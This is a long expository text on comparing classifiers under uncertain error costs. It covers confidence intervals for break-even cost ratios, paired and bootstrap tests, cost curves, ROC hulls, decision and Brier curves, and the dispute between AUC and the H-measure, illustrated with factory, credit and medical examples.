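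### When there is no upper limit

A method for calculating a ratio's confidence interval should be able to return an interval without an upper limit, even though such an interval looks like a mistake. Franz reports a mathematical result that any method that can never return unlimited intervals can be wrong about its confidence level by an arbitrarily large amount. In one published dataset that Franz reanalysed, the denominator was only just distinguishable from zero. Fieller's method gave an upper limit of 498 for the ratio, while the other methods all gave upper limits below 10. Publishing a ratio only when its interval has limits doesn't help either, because the stated confidence level then no longer holds for the published ratios.

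von Luxburg and Franz (2007), in *A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios*, give a picture that makes the unlimited cases less strange. Applied to two classifiers, it works as follows. Plot the difference in misses horizontally and the difference in false alarms vertically, each multiplied by its class share as in the formula. The estimate is a point, the uncertainty is an ellipse around it, and the break-even ratio is the slope of the line from the origin to the point. The slopes of all the lines from the origin that hit the ellipse make up the confidence interval.

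If the ellipse does not touch the vertical axis, the possible slopes have both an upper and a lower limit. If it crosses the axis but misses the origin, very steep positive and negative slopes remain possible, but the test still rules out some ratios. This happens in the factory example with 200 components per classifier. If the ellipse covers the origin, every slope is possible, and the test has not shown that the models differ. If the ellipse lies entirely in a quadrant where one model is better on both errors, that is good evidence that this model dominates.

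### Testing both models on the same cases

The easiest way to narrow the interval is to give both models the same test cases and record each answer. Cases that are hard for one model are usually hard for the other, so much of the luck in the choice of cases cancels out. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), a statistical guide to testing language models, shows that this reduces the variance of the difference between the two scores (the square of its standard error) by twice their covariance, which measures how far the scores rise and fall together from case to case.

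The layout in *Sample size re-estimation in paired comparative diagnostic accuracy studies* fits this purpose. It first splits the cases by true state, then by the results of both tests. Suppose that 1,000 short-lasting components go through both factory classifiers:

| | B misses | B catches |
|---|---|---|
| A misses | 250 | 50 |
| A catches | 110 | 590 |

A still misses 300 and B still misses 360. The classifiers agree on 840 components and disagree on the other 160, which account for the whole difference of 60. The standard error of the 0.03 falls from 0.0105 to about 0.0063. If the classifiers also share 120 of their false alarms on the long-lasting components, the interval for the break-even ratio shrinks from 3.1–17.0 to 3.7–9.1 and no longer includes the story's ratio of 10. A's lead of 7 has a margin of error of about 6, so the test supports A at the first prices with half as many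 components as before.

The counts in the table are invented. How much precision pairing adds depends on how many mistakes the two classifiers share. If they made their mistakes independently, they would share about 108 misses, and the paired test would be no more precise than the unpaired one.

Drummond and Holte warn against the common shortcut of drawing a confidence interval around each model's cost and checking whether the two overlap. Treating overlap as a sign that the models do not differ amounts to assuming that their results are perfectly negatively correlated, which is the worst possible case. In their illustration, the intervals of two classifiers overlap at every combination of costs and prevalence, yet the interval for the difference in their costs always excludes zero.

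### Bootstrapping the difference in cost

The formulas above assume that the estimates follow a bell curve. The bootstrap does without that assumption by drawing new test sets from the old one and seeing how much the result varies. Drummond and Holte adapted it to the comparison of two classifiers over the whole range of costs. In outline:

1. For every test case, record the true class and both models' answers.
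2. Draw as many positives as the test set contains, at random and with replacement, so that some cases appear twice and others not at all. Do the same for the negatives. Keep the two models' answers to a case together.
3. Calculate the difference in expected cost at each cost ratio of interest, using the prevalence expected in deployment.
4. Repeat at least 1,000 times and take the middle 95% of the differences.

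Drawing the two classes separately keeps the number of cases in each class fixed. This is right when the deployment prevalence enters the formula as a separate factor, because chance variation in the test set's class mix is then irrelevant. Keeping both models' answers to each case together preserves the benefit of pairing. *Using the weighted area under the net benefit curve* also recommends using the same samples for both models when comparing medical prediction models, because this makes the intervals accurate and shorter.

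*Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* recommends choosing a few important thresholds and reporting an interval for the difference at each one. Its procedure also refits the models in every round. Refitting is suitable for comparing two ways of building a model, but when the comparison is between two finished products, it adds variation that a buyer will never encounter, so the models should not be refitted.

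Bootstrapping the difference in cost is safer than bootstrapping the break-even ratio. Franz finds that ordinary bootstrap intervals for a ratio fail when the denominator is close to zero, and recommends them only if the denominator's standard error is less than a third of its value. The standard error is 0.21 times the denominator in the factory's paired test, which meets this condition. It is 0.35 times the denominator in the unpaired test with 2,000 components per classifier, slightly too high, and 1.1 times in the one with 200, far too high.

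### Related cases and changing answers

Both methods assume that the test cases are independent, but often they are not. The test components may come from a few production batches, or the scans from a few patients. In Miller's example from language models, the reading test DROP has 9,622 questions but only 588 passages, and the correct standard error was about three times the one that treated every question as independent. If the standard error in the paired factory test were too small by the same factor, correcting it would again remove the upper limit on the break-even ratio. Resampling whole batches or patients instead of single cases accounts for this dependence. The software library *evalci* (2026), which makes paired comparisons of language models, also allows for such groups.

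Language models add another source of chance because the same model can answer the same question differently each time. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separated this variation from the variation due to the choice of questions, and found that it is typically the larger of the two in paired comparisons. Averaging several answers per question can therefore greatly reduce the gap needed to tell two models apart. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, typical models that solve about half the problems must differ by 11 percentage points for an unpaired comparison to reach the usual standard of significance. Pairing reduces this gap to 8 points, and combining pairing with averaging reduces it to between 2 and 4.

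Averaging cannot make up for having few cases, though, because the variation between cases remains. Published error bars may also be too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small.

### Heavy weights on rare errors

A large cost ratio makes a score depend on few cases. Suppose a test set has 10,000 card payments, 100 of them fraudulent, and a model misses 20 frauds and flags 300 honest payments. Chance alone would typically move the number of misses by 4 and false alarms by 17.

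At a cost ratio of 1, the total cost is 320 with a standard error of about 17, or 5%, and nearly all of that uncertainty comes from the false alarms. At a ratio of 100, the total is 2,300 with a standard error of about 400, or 17%, and the misses account for more than 99% of the variance. For estimating the total cost at this ratio, the test set of 10,000 payments is only about as informative as one of 100. A rival model that missed 24 frauds and raised no false alarms would rank lower at this ratio because it missed four more frauds.

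Adding honest payments to this test set would barely reduce the standard error, while adding 300 frauds would roughly halve it. The test set would then have the wrong prevalence, but this does no harm because the formula takes the real prevalence as a separate input. Drummond and Holte show that a cost estimate is most precise roughly where the positives' share of the total weight matches their share of the test set. At a cost ratio of 100 and a prevalence of 1%, frauds carry about half the weight, so a test set with 1% fraud is a poor match.

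The bootstrap can hide this problem completely. If a model misses none of the 100 frauds, every resampled test set also contains no misses, so the estimated uncertainty in the miss rate is zero. Yet a model that misses nearly 3% of frauds would have about a one in twenty chance of catching all 100. At a cost ratio of 100, a 3% miss rate would count as much as about 300 false alarms in 10,000 payments. An evaluator who finds no misses should instead use an exact upper confidence limit for the miss rate.

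*Decision curve analysis* (Vickers, Van Claster and colleagues, 2023) gives a medical example of how quickly the required sample size grows as the cost ratio rises. It compares a hypothetical prostate cancer model, tested on 600 patients, with the policy of doing a biopsy on everyone. At a 10% risk threshold, which implies a cost ratio of 9, a study would need four or five times as many patients to have a reasonable chance of a statistically significant result. At 7.5%, a ratio of about 12, it would need 12,000 patients, and at 5%, a ratio of 19, even 250,000 would probably not be enough. The higher ratio probably explains only part of this growth. At a low threshold, using the model also means a biopsy for almost everyone, so there is little difference to detect.

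### Settled, dependent on the weights, or too small a test

Comparing the confidence interval with the plausible range of cost ratios has three possible results. If the same model is clearly ahead at both ends of the range, meaning that the interval for the difference in cost excludes zero at each end, the order is settled. If one model is clearly ahead at the low end and the other at the high end, the order depends on the weights. If the difference could be zero at either end, the test is too small to determine the order.

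When the operating points are fixed, it is enough to check the two ends of the range of cost ratios. The difference in cost is linear in the cost ratio, and its margin of error never rises above the straight line joining its values at the two ends. A model that is clearly ahead at both ends is therefore clearly ahead everywhere between them. The table applies this to the factory.

| Plausible cost ratios | 200 components each, separate tests | 2,000 each, separate tests | The same 2,000 for both |
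|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | too small to say | settled: B | settled: B |
| 2 to 15 | too small to say | too small to say | depends on the weights |
| 4 to 8 | too small to say | too small to say | too small to say |
| 10 to 15 | too small to say | too small to say | settled: A |

That a ranking depends on the weights is a positive finding, so it needs good evidence, which a small test cannot provide. Two estimated differences between the models with opposite signs are weak evidence of a rank reversal, because two equally good models would often produce the same pattern by chance.

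When the threshold moves with the cost ratio, as in most medical studies, comparing the models only at the two ends of the range is not enough. *Incremental value of renal, metabolic, and inflammatory markers*, a study of models that identify people with cardiovascular disease, checked 30 thresholds. A model with added kidney markers was ahead of the basic model at 29 of them, but the interval for the difference was above zero at only 16. The study did not adjust these intervals for the 30 comparisons. It also did not link the thresholds to any medical decision, so readers cannot tell whether those 16 fall within a plausible range.

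A non-significant difference between two models does not show that they are tied. *Prediction of vancomycin-resistant phenotype in ICU-onset sterile-site Enterococcus-positive cultures*, which compared five models of antibiotic resistance on 259 hospital admissions, treats its non-significant differences as absence of evidence, not as proof that the models are equivalent. To show that two models are practically equal, an evaluator must decide in advance the largest difference in cost that would not matter, and then find that the whole interval for the difference lies within that limit.

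Vickers and colleagues object to using significance tests in such decisions at all. They imagine a statistician who has to catch a train and can take one of two buses. One has arrived in time on 70% of past trips and the other on 67%, a difference far from significant. The statistician should still take the first bus, because the data slightly favour it and staying at the stop is not an option. They argue that a doctor should likewise use the model with the higher expected benefit today, and that uncertainty matters only for deciding whether more research is worthwhile.

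They are right about anyone who has to choose now, if the comparison includes every relevant cost, such as the cost of switching systems. Their argument is weaker for a published ranking, because it is a claim that many people will rely on, and its publisher can always report that two models are too close to separate.

At the second set of prices, the paired test puts B ahead by 2.6 per component, with a margin of error of about 6. B is therefore the right choice for now, but the test is too small to settle which model is better. That would take about 12,000 shared test components instead of 2,000. Whether the larger test is worth the expense depends mainly on how many components the factory will sort.

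## Comparing models across the whole range of costs

A break-even ratio compares two models, each at one threshold. An evaluator with ten models would need 45 of these ratios, and would still not know whether any model is worth using. It is easier to plot every model's expected cost against the error costs and the prevalence together.

### Drawing a cost curve

Drummond and Holte fold the cost ratio and the prevalence into one number, PC(+), short for "probability times cost":

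**PC(+) = prevalence × C_FN / [prevalence × C_FN + (1 − prevalence) × C_FP]**

PC(+) is the share of the total cost that would come from missed positives if a model got every case wrong. It ranges from 0, where only false alarms matter, to 1, where only misses matter, and equals the prevalence when both errors cost the same. Half the factory's components are short-lasting (the positive class), so its PC(+) is *r*/(*r* + 1), which is 0.91 at the first prices and 0.82 at the second.

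PC(+) goes on the horizontal axis. The vertical axis is the normalised expected cost, which is a model's expected cost divided by the cost of getting every case wrong. After this division, the expected-cost formula becomes

**normalised expected cost = FNR × PC(+) + FPR × (1 − PC(+))**

A model with a fixed threshold has fixed error rates, so its graph is a straight line from its false positive rate on the left edge to its false negative rate on the right edge. Classifier A's line falls from 0.46 to 0.30, and B's rises from 0.14 to 0.36. They cross at a PC(+) of 0.84, which is equivalent to the break-even ratio of 5.3. B has the lower cost to the left of the crossing, and A does to the right.

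The vertical gap between two lines is the size of the lead as a share of the worst possible cost. At the first prices, A is at 0.3145 and B is at 0.3400, a gap of 0.0255. Getting every component wrong would cost an average of 0.5 × 500 + 0.5 × 50 = 275 per component, so A's lead is worth 0.0255 × 275 ≈ 7 per component, as before. The worst possible cost changes with the prices, so equal gaps at different places on the plot can be worth different amounts of money.

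Cost curves are also easy to average. An evaluator who tests a model at several sites can average its lines point by point to get its average cost. Holte and Drummond, in *Cost-sensitive Classifier Evaluation using Cost Curves*, point out that there is no agreed way to average ROC curves, and that none of the proposed ways yields the average performance.

### The credit-screening example

The two models of Japanese credit applications from the previous section are a decision tree grown by C4.5, a widely used program, and a one-question rule, which is a tree with a single level. Their lines cross once, at a PC(+) of 0.445, which Holte (2006) gives as "roughly 0.45" in *Elaboration on Two Points Raised*. The C4.5 tree has the lower cost below that value, and the one-level tree has the lower cost above it.

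Good applicants are the positives, so if approving a bad applicant is five times as bad as refusing a good one, the cost ratio is 0.2. If 70% of applicants are good, PC(+) is 0.32 and the C4.5 tree has the lower expected cost. If 90% are good, PC(+) is 0.64 and the one-level tree has the lower expected cost. The better model changes at about 80%, so a bank with the same error costs might need a different model if its share of good applicants changed.

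Holte used the example to reply to the statistician David Hand, who had argued that small differences between classifiers are irrelevant because conditions in practice are so uncertain. Holte agreed in general but made an exception for uncertainty about costs and class shares. If one model's line is lower across the whole plot, even a small lead holds whatever the costs. Holte conceded that the method doesn't help when the cases within a class change, as when defaulters start to look more like good customers.

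### Models that always give the same answer

Every cost plot should also include two lines, one for labelling every case negative and one for labelling every case positive. The first rises from 0 on the left to 1 on the right, because labelling every case negative misses all the positives and raises no false alarms. The second falls from 1 to 0. A model is worth using only where its line is below both.

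| PC(+) | Cost ratio at the factory | A | B | All "long" | All "short" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.70 | 2.3 | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.84 | 5.3 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| 0.91 | 10 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.91 | 0.09 |

B has a lower expected cost than both constant answers when PC(+) is between 0.18 and 0.70, which at the factory means cost ratios from 0.22 to 2.4. A beats both constant answers only between 0.40 and 0.64, and B has a lower expected cost than A throughout that range, so A is never the best choice, whatever the costs.

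The crossing at 0.84 is outside both useful ranges. At that point, labelling every component "short-lasting" costs about half as much as using either classifier. At the first prices from Dyrland and colleagues, this policy earns 65 per component, compared with 3.5 for A. At the second prices, it earns 50, compared with 7.3 for B. The paired test in the previous section established the order of A and B for cost ratios from 10 to 15. Neither classifier is worth running at those ratios either, so the manager has no use for that result.

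A rank reversal outside the useful range therefore matters only if the constant answer is impossible, because the choice is then between A and B again. For example, the factory might not find buyers for enough expensive devices to use up all its components, and no hospital can operate on every patient.

Published comparisons can also test models at costs where a constant answer would do better. Drummond and Holte approximately reproduced an earlier experiment that compared ways of adapting decision trees to unequal costs, using a dataset of sonar echoes and cost ratios of 1, 2, 5 and 10. One set of trees was useful only for PC(+) from 0.28 to 0.75, and the other only from 0.25 to 0.82. Ratios of 5 and 10 correspond to about 0.85 and 0.92 on that dataset, outside both ranges, so half of the tests compared trees that did worse than a constant answer. Readers could not have seen this from a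 table of costs that left out the constant answers.

### The lower envelope and the convex hull

Moving a model's threshold changes its error rates, which gives the model a new line. If the user can choose the threshold freely, only the lowest line at each PC(+) matters. The lowest segments of these lines join to form the lower envelope, which is the model's cost curve.

Suppose that classifier B could also run at a stricter and a looser threshold, with the invented error rates below.

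| Setting | FPR | FNR | Cheapest when PC(+) is |
|---|---|---|---|
| all "long" | 0 | 1 | below 0.11 |
| strict threshold | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.11 to 0.27 |
| threshold as tested | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0.27 to 0.52 |
| loose threshold | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.52 to 0.83 |
| all "short" | 1 | 0 | above 0.83 |

The extra thresholds widen B's useful range from 0.18–0.70 to 0.11–0.83. The factory's first prices, at 0.91, are still outside it.

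ROC space shows the same information, with each setting as a dot. A string stretched tightly over the top of the five dots, from the bottom left corner to the top right, would trace what Provost and Fawcett call the ROC convex hull. They show that a model can have the lowest expected cost only if it touches the hull. Each corner of the hull corresponds to one line of the lower envelope, and each straight piece corresponds to a point where the envelope switches lines. For the settings in the table, the pieces have slopes of 8, 2.7, 0.92 and 0.2. Equal-cost lines with slope *S* correspond to a PC(+) of 1/(1 + *S*), which gives the boundaries 0.11, 0.27, 0.52 and 0.83.

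The hull also shows why classifier A is never the best choice, although B does not dominate it. Even if B can be used only at its tested threshold, the line from B to the top right corner, which represents always predicting positive, passes above A. At A's false positive rate of 0.46, the line is at a true positive rate of 0.77, while A reaches 0.70. So for any weights on the two errors, either B or always predicting positive does better than A. Checking models in pairs for dominance would miss this, so with more than two models it is better to compute the hull.

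Provost and Fawcett use the hull to test a choice of model against a range of costs. In one of their examples, negatives outnumber positives 5 to 1, a false alarm costs $10 to $20 and a miss costs $200 to $250. A miss therefore costs 10 to 25 times as much as a false alarm, which puts the slope between 1/5 and 1/2. One model is best across that whole range, so the uncertainty affects only the exact threshold it should use. When the slope ranges from 1/2 to 3 instead, three different models are each best over part of the range.

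In two studies, the best model usually depended on the costs. Provost and Fawcett cite Andrew Bradley's study of six medical datasets and six learning algorithms, in which no algorithm was best under all conditions on any dataset. In their own earlier study of ten public datasets, only one dataset had an algorithm that was best under all conditions.

These counts probably overstate the practical problem, because they include every crossing, even those that occur under extreme conditions or involve tiny differences. On a dataset of satellite images, the lead changed six times, but three of those changes were between two settings of the same method and may well be due to chance. Two others came at PC(+) values of about 0.03 and 0.95, where always predicting the same class is often hard to beat. By contrast, on a dataset of road images the lead changed only once, at a PC(+) of about 0.72, and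 many applications could fall on either side of that value.

A user who expects costs to change can keep all the models on the hull and switch between them. Provost and Fawcett prove that, if the measured error rates are accurate, this hybrid never has a higher expected cost than any available model, whatever the costs and class shares. The user can also mix two neighbouring settings by choosing between them at random for each case. Choosing between B's tested and loose thresholds with a fair coin would give a false positive rate of 0.27 and a false negative rate of 0.24. Mixing cannot lower the expected cost below that of the better setting, but it helps when a rule caps the false positive rate at 0.27. Drummond and Holte find such a cap equally easy to apply on an ROC plot and on a cost curve, but they recommend ROC plots for teams that can handle only a fixed number of alerts.

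### Decision curves

Medical researchers usually draw a different plot. Vickers and Elkin introduced the decision curve in 2006 to compare prediction models by their clinical consequences without collecting any data beyond the test set. Its horizontal axis is the threshold probability *p*, the risk at which a doctor or patient would choose treatment, which implies a cost ratio of (1 − *p*)/*p*. Its vertical axis is the net benefit. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* gives a formula for it, which in the terms used here is

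**net benefit = prevalence × (1 − FNR) − (1 − prevalence) × FPR × *p*/(1 − *p*)**

Net benefit is the share of all patients whom the model correctly flags minus the share whom it wrongly flags, with the second share scaled down at low thresholds because a false alarm then does less harm than a miss. Suppose that 20% of patients have a disease, the threshold is 10%, and a model catches 90% of the ill and flags 40% of the healthy. Its net benefit is 0.18 − 0.32/9, or about 0.144. Treating everyone has a net benefit of 0.20 − 0.80/9, or about 0.111. The difference of 0.033 is equivalent to finding 33 more ill patients per 1,000 patients with no extra false alarms.

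When expected cost is measured in units of one miss, net benefit equals the prevalence minus the expected cost. In the example, the expected cost is 0.02 + 0.32/9, or about 0.056, and the net benefit is 0.20 − 0.056 = 0.144. Flores and colleagues prove the same relationship in their own notation. A decision curve and a cost curve therefore rank models in the same order at any single cost ratio, as long as the models make the same decisions in both.

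The two plots run in opposite directions, because misses matter most at the left end of a decision curve and at the right end of a cost curve. A decision curve also uses the study population's prevalence, so a hospital with a different share of ill patients needs to redraw it. On a cost curve, that hospital only needs to look at a different PC(+). The constant answers appear on decision curves as "treat all" and "treat none", and authors nearly always include them, which is good practice. In *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education*, for example, the model had a higher net benefit than both over most, but not all, of the planned range of thresholds.

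Another difference, which can change a ranking, is that the threshold probability both sets the weight on false alarms and determines which patients count as positive, as Vickers and colleagues explain. At a threshold of 10%, the curve is calculated as if doctors treat everyone to whom the model assigns a risk of at least 10%, even if another cut-off would work better.

A lower envelope reflects only how well a model separates patients with and without the disease, while a decision curve also includes the harm from wrong risk estimates. The difference matters for models that are poorly calibrated. (In a well-calibrated model, for example, about 20% of the patients given a 20% risk have the disease.) Vickers and colleagues cite a comparison of two prostate cancer models in which the Sunnybrook model separated patients better than its rival, but its risk estimates were partly miscalibrated.

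### What if nobody knows the best threshold?

Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2011), in *Brier Curves*, object that the lower envelope is too optimistic because it assumes the user finds the best threshold for every combination of costs and prevalence. In practice, users choose a threshold on one set of cases and apply it to others, where it may no longer be the best.

They propose plotting the cost that results when the user treats the model's probabilities as accurate and applies the threshold that the costs imply. They call the result a Brier curve because the area under it equals the Brier score, a well-known score for probability forecasts. The curve can touch the lower envelope but never goes below it, and the distance between them is the extra cost of relying on the model's own probabilities.

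A small example in their paper, with six positive and four negative cases, shows that the two plots can rank models differently. The table compares two of the models, here called X and Y, at a cost ratio of 0.82, where the implied threshold is 55%.

| | Threshold of 55% | Best threshold in hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| X | 4 misses, 0 false alarms, cost 3.3 | 3 misses, 0 false alarms, cost 2.5 |
| Y | 3 misses, 1 false alarm, cost 3.5 | 0 misses, 2 false alarms, cost 2.0 |

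X has the lower cost if users apply the thresholds implied by the predicted probabilities, but Y does if they find the best threshold. With the best thresholds, the ranking of X and Y reverses once, at a cost ratio of 0.67. With the implied thresholds, it reverses three times, at about 1, 1.2 and 1.8. A third model gave nine of the ten cases at most a 22% chance of being positive, although six were positive. Its Brier curve is worse than those of X and Y everywhere, but with the best thresholds it beats each of them over a small range of costs.

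Ten cases can show that such disagreements are possible, but not that they are common. Drummond and Holte had already found a large gap on the sonar data, using naive Bayes, a simple method whose probabilities are often too extreme. With its threshold set to match the operating conditions, it did worse almost everywhere than with the best threshold. For PC(+) below 0.2 or above 0.7, it did considerably worse than always giving the same answer. They also warned that an envelope built by picking the best thresholds on a test set is a biased estimate, and that an unbiased estimate requires fresh test data. Both pairs of curves rest on the same facts, so the choice between them depends on which assumption suits the user.

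Brier curves have the opposite weakness, because they penalise a model for poorly calibrated probabilities, which may be easy to fix. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues recalibrated a naive Bayes model of voting records, adjusting its probabilities to match the observed frequencies in the training data. Its Brier curve moved closer to the lower envelope, except between cost proportions of 0.2 and 0.4, where the recalibration failed. A buyer with a few thousand labelled cases could do the same in an afternoon, and should try it before rejecting an otherwise good model for bad probabilities.

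### Fixed or re-tuned thresholds

The right plot depends on what the user will do with the threshold. If a product returns only a yes or a no, the user cannot move the threshold, so each model's plot is a single straight line. If the user will act on the model's probabilities as they are, a Brier curve or a decision curve is appropriate. The lower envelope suits users who will tune the threshold on their own data. To plot it, however, the evaluator should split the test cases, choose the best threshold for each cost ratio on one part and measure the cost on the other.

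Testing a model only at its default threshold can make it look useless when it isn't. In the invented example above, at a cost ratio of 3, classifier B has a cost of 0.31 at its tested threshold, which is more than the 0.25 for labelling everything "short". At the loose threshold, its cost is 0.19. If a rival model's developers had tuned their threshold for that cost ratio and B's had not, the ranking would partly reflect the difference in tuning. Evaluators should therefore choose thresholds the same way for every model in a ranking, and state how they did it.

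Evaluators should mark the plausible range of costs on whichever plot they use, because the plot's full width can be misleading. For a condition that affects 1% of cases, cost ratios from 2 to 15 correspond to PC(+) values from 0.02 to 0.13, a narrow strip at the left edge that needs enlarging.

Flores and colleagues give a medical example from a large breast cancer dataset. Guidelines disagree about the risk at which women should take the preventive drug tamoxifen. Proposed thresholds range from 1.66% to 3%, which correspond to cost ratios from about 59 down to 32. The researchers trained one model with a setting aimed at a 2% threshold. Between 1.66% and 3%, it had a lower expected cost than the three other models, and moderate changes to these limits did not affect the order. Its cost rose steeply at higher thresholds, which are irrelevant to a doctor deciding about tamoxifen, and it came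 last over the full range of costs.

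## What AUC, F1 and other single scores assume about costs

A cost curve shows a model's performance at every cost ratio, but a leaderboard usually sorts models by one number. Some scores fix the cost ratio, as accuracy does by setting it to 1. Others, such as the area under the ROC curve, amount to an average over many cost ratios. With a few, including F1, the implied ratio changes from model to model. Anyone who ranks models by one of these scores accepts its weights, usually without knowing what they are.

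### Averaging over uncertain costs

Suppose the factory manager thinks the two sets of prices are equally likely. If the classifiers' decisions are fixed, the manager can average the prices and treat the result as certain. A long-lasting component now earns 30 if labelled correctly and loses 50 if not, while the other two entries stay at −335 and 165. At these prices A earns 4.1 per component and B earns 1.9, the same as their average earnings under the two original sets. Dyrland and colleagues give the general rule, which assumes that uncertainty about the gains is independent of uncertainty about each case's true class. The rule also applies to a model that will have several uses with different costs.

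The manager has to average the costs, not the cost ratios. Suppose the first set of prices has only a 20% chance. The average cost of a false alarm is then 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 110 = 98, and a miss still costs 500. The ratio is therefore 5.1, just below the break-even ratio of 5.3, so B ranks first. Averaging the two ratios, 10 and 4.5, with the same chances gives 5.6, which wrongly puts A first. Averaging a score can cause a similar problem. Lombardo and colleagues propose an averaged version of weighted accuracy that divides each cost by the worst possible cost before averaging, so it can rank models differently from expected cost when the classes differ in size.

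The rule also fails if the user will learn the costs before setting the threshold. Take classifier B with the three thresholds from the previous section, and suppose that PC(+) is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8, with the same worst possible cost in both cases. At the average value of 0.5, the tested threshold is best and costs 0.25. But a user who can re-tune would use the strict threshold at 0.2, for a cost of 0.16, and the loose one at 0.8, for a cost of 0.176. The average cost is then 0.168 rather than 0.25, so the evaluator has to average along the cost curve.

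This can change a ranking. A rival product that returns only yes or no, with both error rates at 0.22, has an expected cost of 0.22 at every PC(+). It beats B at the average costs but loses if the user re-tunes B.

Dyrland and colleagues argue that averages over thresholds are irrelevant, because one should average the gains first and then pick the single best threshold. They are right if someone has to fix the threshold before knowing the costs. Their argument doesn't apply to a bank that adjusts its lending threshold as the economy changes, because the bank can choose each threshold after it knows the current costs.

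### Hand's objection to AUC

AUC, the area under the ROC curve, equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. It is 0.5 for a model that cannot tell the classes apart and 1 for a perfect one. Calculating it requires no threshold or error costs, which probably explains much of its popularity. Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2013), in *When is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve an appropriate...*, estimated that more than 6,000 papers a year were using it.

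David Hand showed that AUC nevertheless has costs built into it if people use it to judge decisions. The argument, in Hand (2009), *Measuring classifier performance*, describes costs by a number *c*, which is the cost of a false alarm divided by the sum of the two error costs. By Elkan's threshold rule, *c* is also the probability at which a user should start labelling cases positive, so a *c* of 0.1 means a cost ratio of 9. The steps, for a well-calibrated model, are:

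1. For each value of *c*, let the user choose the threshold with the lowest expected cost, which is *c* itself.
2. Average these lowest costs over some distribution of *c*.
3. As that distribution, take the spread of the model's own predicted probabilities across all cases.

The average cost, in units of the two error costs combined, then comes to

**2 × prevalence × (1 − prevalence) × (1 − AUC)**

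Ranking models by AUC on a shared test set is the same as ranking them by their lowest cost, averaged over a different distribution of error costs for each model. Hand calls this incoherent because the relative harm of two errors depends on the problem and cannot depend on the model being tested. The averages are therefore on different scales and should not be compared directly.

In an invented example, half of all cases are positive and two models, M and N, are perfectly calibrated. Model M gives half the cases a 10% probability of being positive and the other half 90%. Model N gives 30% of cases a probability of 0%, 40% of cases 50%, and 30% of cases 100%. N has the higher AUC, 0.92 against 0.90. Yet if the two errors cost the same, M gets 10% of cases wrong and N gets 20% wrong. M's AUC doesn't reflect this advantage because it averages performance only over cost ratios of 9 and 1/9, which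 correspond to M's predictions of 10% and 90%. N's AUC puts 40% of its weight on a ratio of 1 and the rest on extreme ratios, where N makes no costly mistakes.

### The H-measure

Hand's remedy was to keep the average of lowest costs but use the same distribution of *c* for every model. The resulting score is

**H = 1 − (average lowest cost of the model) / (average lowest cost of a model that cannot separate the classes)**

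so it is 0 for a useless model and 1 for a perfect one. The original default distribution was Beta(2, 2), a symmetric hump that peaks at equal costs and falls to zero at both ends. With this default, H is 0.69 for M and 0.60 for N, the opposite of their order by AUC.

AUC and H can also rank models differently on real data. In one example, Hand fitted two simple models to data on a small set of bank customers. One used age, children, other dependants and phone ownership, and had an AUC of 0.567 and an H of 0.038. The other used housing and debt payments, and had an AUC of 0.591 and an H of 0.035. Both models are nearly useless and Hand gives no error bars, so this is evidence that the scores can disagree, but not that the first model is better.

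*A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance* (Hand and Anagnostopoulos, 2012) replaced the symmetric default distribution with Beta(1 + prevalence, 2 − prevalence), which peaks where *c* equals the prevalence. At a prevalence of 1%, the peak is at a cost ratio of 99. Researchers had written in with data in which as few as 0.032% of cases belonged to the class of interest, and a symmetric distribution seemed wrong for them. Hand and Anagnostopoulos reasoned that errors on the rarer class are usually more serious, as with card fraud.

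That is often true of fraud, but rarity alone doesn't make an error harmful. The new default distribution is also so wide that its peak matters little. At 1% prevalence, about half its weight falls on cost ratios below 2.4, and about a quarter on ratios below 1, where a false alarm is worse than a miss. A bank that loses a hundred times as much on a missed fraud as on a false alarm would learn little from such an average.

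Hand and Anagnostopoulos recommend reporting H twice, once with the standard distribution and once with the researcher's own. The second is more useful. For the second, they suggest a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + (*k* − 2)*g* and 1 + (*k* − 2)(1 − *g*), where *g* is the best guess at *c*, and *k* is at least 3 and larger for a more confident guess. Evaluators should state the parameters of whichever distribution they use, because the 2012 paper is inconsistent about the default for equal classes, which is Beta(2, 2) in the text but Beta(1.5, 1.5) by the formula.

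### The reply from Flach and colleagues

In *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance* (2011), Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri accepted Hand's algebra but rejected the assumption that users choose the best threshold for every cost. They object to the lower envelope for the same reason, and add that some users have never heard of ROC curves.

They assume instead that the user picks a case at random and takes its score as the threshold, whatever the costs are. If every value of PC(+) is equally likely, then

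**expected normalised cost = (1 − AUC)/2 + 1/4**

The distribution of costs is now the same for all models, so Hand's objection no longer applies.

By this formula, even a perfect model has an expected cost of 1/4, because a random threshold usually misclassifies some cases although the model ranks them all correctly. The defence also assumes that a user who thinks a miss is a hundred times worse than a false alarm is no more likely to choose a low threshold than a user who thinks the opposite. Hardly anyone chooses thresholds that way when deploying a model. Hand's assumption is too optimistic, but a user with a few thousand labelled cases can come close to meeting it.

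Hand and Anagnostopoulos answered in their 2013 paper that the problem remains even if costs are never mentioned. Drawing thresholds from a model's own scores means treating a 90% threshold as likely for one model and unlikely for another. They did find AUC coherent for screening in which the user flags a set share of all cases, whatever their scores. If every share from 0 to 100% is equally likely, the average proportion of positives caught is prevalence/2 + (1 − prevalence) × AUC. But they doubt that such an even spread is ever realistic. A security team that can investigate only 200 of a million daily events, for example, can flag at most 0.02% of them.

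The two sides now disagree less. *Notes on the H-measure of classifier performance* (Hand and Anagnostopoulos, 2021) limits the objection to users who set the threshold to minimise cost. Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2012) advise evaluators to assume a method of setting thresholds that fits what users will know about their costs and class shares, and then to compare expected losses under that method. On that advice, AUC is a poor guide for anyone who will tune a threshold to known costs.

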